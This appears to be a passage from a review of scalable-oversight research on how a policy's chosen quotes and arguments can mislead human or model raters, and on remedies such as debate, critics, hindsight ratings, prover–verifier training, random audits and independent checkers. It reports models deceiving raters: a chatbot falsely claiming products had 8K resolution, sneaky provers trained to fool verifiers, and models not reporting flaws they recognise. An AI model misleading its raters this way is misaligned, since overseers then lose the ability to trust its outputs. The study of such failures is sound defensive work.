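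A policy that answers questions with quotes normally picks its own answer, and a good policy usually picks the right one. Researchers call this setup open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues used it when their freelancers checked GPT-4's answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that open consultancy is a cleaner baseline than assigning the model an answer, since a model may argue badly for an answer it would never have given.

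The difference can change which protocol looks better. Let q be the share of questions on which the adviser defends the right answer, a the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Then

judge's accuracy = q · a + (1 − q) · b

In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, judges were right 60% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong answer (b). If consultants were honest half the time, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer (a). If these rates stayed the same when consultants picked their own answers, and consultants picked correctly 86% of the time, judges would be 84% accurate, the same as in debate. If consultants picked correctly 95% of the time, judges would be nearly 87% accurate, and debate would look slightly worse.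 Debate's whole ten-point advantage therefore depends on the consultant often being wrong.

But the gap in approval between right and wrong answers, which matters more for training, doesn't depend on q. The human consultants won approval for about 88% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones, a gap of 48 points. In the human debates, right answers won 84% of the time and wrong answers 16%, a gap of 68.

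These calculations assume that a policy's own mistakes are as easy to spot as the wrong answers researchers assign. Kenton and colleagues tested this assumption with their existing transcripts. For open consultancy, they kept only the transcripts where the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when it answered the question directly. For open debate, they called the debater arguing for that answer the "protagonist" and measured how often the judge sided with it.

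Judges in open consultancy sided with the consultant about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong, so they were very accurate when it was right and inaccurate when it was wrong. In open debate, judges sided with the protagonist less often. They were slightly less accurate than in open consultancy when the protagonist's answer was right, and much more accurate when it was wrong.

Debate lost all of its advantage in average accuracy. Open consultancy was more accurate than open debate on the tasks with a hidden text, and about equally accurate on the others. The usual comparison, which assigns the answers, therefore greatly overstates how many more verdicts debate would get right if the policy chose its own. But it doesn't overstate the problem with one-sided advice on questions the policy gets wrong, and may understate it. One likely reason is that a strong model tends to make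 its own mistakes on hard questions, where the wrong answer also looks right to the judge. By contrast, many of the wrong answers assigned to a model are on questions it could have answered correctly, and models trained to be honest may defend them poorly.

This result has two limits. First, the consultants had not chosen their answers, and the judges didn't know that these were the answers the model preferred. A judge who knew that the adviser was usually right would probably trust it more, and so accept even more of its mistakes. Second, the judges were language models, so it is uncertain how closely human raters would follow the same pattern.

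Assigned answers matter even more when researchers train the advisers. Arnesen and colleagues' consultants could raise their reward only by arguing more persuasively, because they could not choose which answer to defend. WebGPT could also raise its reward by finding a better answer. Consultancy training did not improve the judge's accuracy, which is therefore good evidence about training for persuasion but weaker evidence about training a policy that can also learn to give correct answers.

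## Evidence that the policy does not choose

In a debate, each side still chooses its own evidence, and the rater relies on the opponent to expose what that side left out. Developers can instead give the rater information that the policy had no part in choosing, or base the reward on something other than the rater's first impression. These remedies interrupt the training loop at different points, and each has a drawback.

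### The whole source

If the rater and the reward model receive the whole page, the policy gains nothing by choosing where a quote stops. Anyone who reads far enough can see the hospital's later paragraph about carrots. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full story to both the policy and the reward model, accuracy rose to 72% instead of staying near chance.

The main drawback is the time it takes people. At 250 words a minute, a rater needs about 15 minutes to read one of those stories, five times as long as Wen and colleagues allowed their evaluators. Showing the rater only a few sentences on either side of each quote would be faster, but could leave out the hospital's later paragraph.

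The policy also still picks the page, so it can still leave out whole studies.

### A separate search

A separate search also takes the choice of page away from the policy. In the 20-passage example, a naive rater who sees one random passage is right 80% of the time, and one who follows the majority of three random passages is right 90% of the time. The 90% is better than the 81% from a debate with five passages a side, because a random sample tends to reflect the balance of the whole pool.

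Search engines don't draw passages at random, though, and the pages they rank highest may repeat a popular myth. Developers could deliberately search for contrary passages, but in the same example that search would find one for 98.8% of true claims. A single contrary passage is then as weak as a single supporting one. The search has to cover both sides, and the rater needs to know roughly how much evidence it found for each.

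The fact-checking assistant in *Human-AI Complementarity* looked for evidence on both sides, and its quotes helped raters who had little practice. The researchers also reduced the number of sentences people had to rate. They accepted the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people, who decided by majority vote. Accuracy on all the sentences was 87.7% with the assistant alone, 89.3% with the help of unaided people, and 91.3% with the help of people who saw the search results and quotes. The people with quotes rated about 15 sentences an hour.

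Practice may explain some of the last gain, because the raters with quotes worked later than the unaided ones and some of them had done the task before. When unaided raters repeated the task with more practice, the combined accuracy was 90.3%. Under this arrangement, people also never see the assistant's confident mistakes, which made up about three-quarters of the remaining errors (calculated from the published figures).

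### An assistant with its own reward

An assistant can also point out faults instead of fetching passages. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used RLHF to train models to criticise code written by other models. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless".

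The critic's reward doesn't depend on whether a rater approves the code. But critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject good code. People working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist.

RLHF rewards a critic for critiques that people like, and people may like a convincing account of a bug that doesn't exist. Developers could instead reward the critic for making raters more accurate. On questions with known answers, they would record the probability that a rater gives to the correct verdict before and after reading the critique, and use the change as the reward. If the probability rises from 60% to 75%, the reward is 0.15. If an invented bug lowers it from 60% to 40%, the reward is -0.2.

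This reward requires known answers, which are hardest to get for the questions where raters most need help. An assistant trained on easy questions might not help on harder ones. The two studies above don't test this reward, because one assistant learned to check facts and the other learned from people's preferences.

### Criticism from the model that wrote the answer

Asking the policy to criticise its own answer is cheaper. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one model to summarise a particular aspect of a text and to write critiques of such summaries. Raters listed all the faults they could find in a summary, either without help or with up to eight of the model's critiques. With the critiques, they found about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer.

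Some summaries contained a flaw that their human writers had deliberately made hard to detect. Raters found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The researchers judged 71% of the faults listed with critiques to be valid, compared with 73% without them, so the critiques did not lead raters to make many more false complaints. With critiques, raters found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries instead of 54%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The critiques therefore changed the ratings, which they would have to do to affect training.

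Here the policy still supplies the information, but it is asked for faults. It had learned to write critiques by imitating people, so it had no incentive to protect its answers. If a single reward covered both the answer and the critique, the policy could earn more reward by mentioning only trivial faults. Saunders and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning and say they don't know whether their results would hold with it.

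Even without that incentive, a model may fail to report flaws that it can recognise. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had the model write two answers to each question and chose between them in two ways:

- **Recognition:** the model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the answer with the lower estimate wins.
- **Reporting:** the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether the critique is valid and how serious the fault is, and the answer with the less serious fault wins.

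If the first method picks better answers, the model's estimates contain information that its critiques don't give the person. For example, the model might correctly rate the "yes" answer about carrots as probably flawed, but write a critique that mentions only that the answer is short.

The models did better at recognition than at reporting on the summaries and on logic puzzles, but worse on addition and on multiple-choice reading questions. On the summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models. This gap doesn't show that the models were hiding anything because, as Saunders and colleagues suggest, a model may recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries tend to be poor without knowing what is wrong with a particular one. The models are from 2022, so the size of the gap could be quite different today.

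### Ratings given after the outcome

Raters could also wait until they know what happened when someone followed the advice. A persuasive quote then does little to raise the rating if the advice turns out badly. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this mainly with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. In one case, a shopper needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed two of them did, while one trained on ratings given after the outcome said none did.

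Waiting for real outcomes is slow and can harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A language model played the shopper, chose a product, learned whether it met the shopper's needs, and then rated the chatbot. The part of the simulation that determines the product's features must not depend on the conversation. Otherwise, the simulation could treat the chatbot's false claim about 8K as true, and the chatbot could be rewarded for it. Even with this separation, the simulation can be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't bias it in its own favour.

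Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. True utility is −1 if the shopper buys a product that doesn't meet their needs, 0 if they buy nothing, and up to 1 if they buy a suitable product, with 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
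| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned the outcome. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in honesty, at least when the rater has no other way to check.

The shopping task suits this method because a table of features determines the outcome. Many factual answers have no such outcome. Someone who eats more carrots because of answer A may never find out whether it was true. A simulator that reproduces the myth that carrots improve eyesight would report better eyesight and so reward the false answer, although a persuasive quote would not increase the reward. Liang and colleagues also expect a simple simulation to be inadequate for decisions whose effects occur over many stages.

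### Answers that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The problems had known answers, and the verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover was sometimes told to be helpful and sometimes to be sneaky. When helpful, it received the most reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and when sneaky, for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the next round, a new verifier was trained on solutions from all the earlier provers.

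Known answers therefore set the verifier's standard, and the sneaky prover supplies the misleading examples that the verifier has to learn to reject.

Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a prover only to be correct made its solutions more accurate but harder for the contractors to judge. After prover–verifier training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as before any training, and more of them were correct. But fewer were correct than after training for correctness alone, a difference that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The prover–verifier training also produced a sneaky prover whose errors became harder for people to spot, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

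Another of their tests is closer to rating answers using evidence that the model itself supplies. They trained provers only to convince a fixed verifier, with no reward for being right. Against early verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size, this training drove the prover's accuracy below 20%, and verifiers of that size remained vulnerable until the fourth round. Verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size withstood every attack after the initial round, at least for the 8,000 training steps tested.

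The verifier's relative size also mattered in the main training. Training became unstable when the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and the verifier did not become harder to fool when it was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poorly chosen settings caused these results, but they suspect that a very small verifier can't follow the solutions and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

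The method would be harder to apply to quotes. A written solution to a maths problem usually contains everything needed to check it, but a quote verifier would also need access to the source or a separate search.

### Checking one answer in twenty

When full checks are too expensive to run on every answer, developers can check a random sample and penalise misleading evidence heavily. Suppose misleading evidence raises the reward by g. Developers fully check a share p of the answers, and the policy loses L whenever they catch it. Its average gain from misleading evidence is

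g − pL

so the penalty removes the incentive only if pL > g. If developers check one answer in 20, L must be more than 20g. If the checks catch only half of the misleading answers, L must be more than 40g. The policy also must not be able to predict which answers developers will check.

Developers could subtract this penalty from the training reward, but they would have to check answers throughout training. DR Tulu's final run produced about a million reports, so checking one in 20 would mean 50,000 full checks. At $7.50 per claim, the price of careful fact-checking in an earlier example, checking ten claims in each sampled report would cost $3.75 million.

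Checking some of the comparisons that train the reward model would take less work, but the reward model may not pass the penalty on to the policy, because a developer may intend a penalty of 20g while the comparison records only that the misleading answer lost.

The reward model also receives the same text whether or not anyone checked it. Suppose misleading answers win 73% of unchecked comparisons against honest ones, which gives them a one-point reward advantage under the Bradley–Terry formula. If developers check 5% of the comparisons and the honest answer wins all of those, misleading answers still win 69% overall, and their advantage falls only to 0.82 points. To remove the advantage, developers would have to check about 32% of the comparisons, or count each checked comparison about nine times in training.

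This assumes that nothing in the text reveals which answers are misleading. If misleading answers tend to cite weak sources, for example, the reward model could learn from the checked comparisons to give lower scores to all answers that cite weak sources.

### Degrees of independence

Evidence gathered separately from the policy can still repeat the policy's mistakes. If the policy and a separate searcher send the same query to the same search engine, they will probably get the same pages. Those pages may also copy one another. In the 20-passage example, two supporting passages from separate random searches would justify 94% confidence in the claim. If there is a 50% chance that the second passage is a copy of the first, the two passages justify only 86% confidence.

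Assistants built from language models can share mistakes in the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With no correlation this equals n, and with perfect correlation it equals one. The table gives results for the same 400 pairs of answers.

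| Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Those six large models and the five open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three leading models from three companies therefore provided little more independent information than one. They were still the most accurate group, so independence doesn't make up for a lack of ability. The "equivalent" number measures how much the group's average error rate varies and doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

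*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but the causes are uncertain. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one reason. An unexpected outcome also pushes the errors of all forecasts of that event in the same direction. If three forecasters each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, they will all be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, even if they share no training.

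*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models with the same developer or architecture. Hossain and colleagues found that error correlation among leading models was almost the same whether or not they came from the same company. Both found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, as did *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). A developer may therefore find it harder to get an independent second opinion as models improve, even from a competitor's model.

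Several studies have compared a model's checks of its own work with checks by other models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from checking as how much more accurate the accepted answers were than all the original answers together. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers written by themselves or by closely related models. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, so the benefit for factual questions may be smaller.

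The other results are mixed:

- In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower when criticising its own reasoning than when criticising that of other models.
- In *ACT as Human* (2025), GPT-4o correctly flagged 160 of its own errors on questions about medical images. Five other models flagged between 149 and 170 of them, so there was little advantage in using a different model.
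- Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by the same model in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model.

Song's result suggests that different models detect different errors, but the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The gain could therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Song also excluded one batch of the same-model reviews because its origin was uncertain, and could not verify the rest.

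These studies test whether models can find errors, without involving human raters. Neither these studies nor the earlier experiments with human raters show how many fewer false answers raters would accept if the policy did not choose the quotes.
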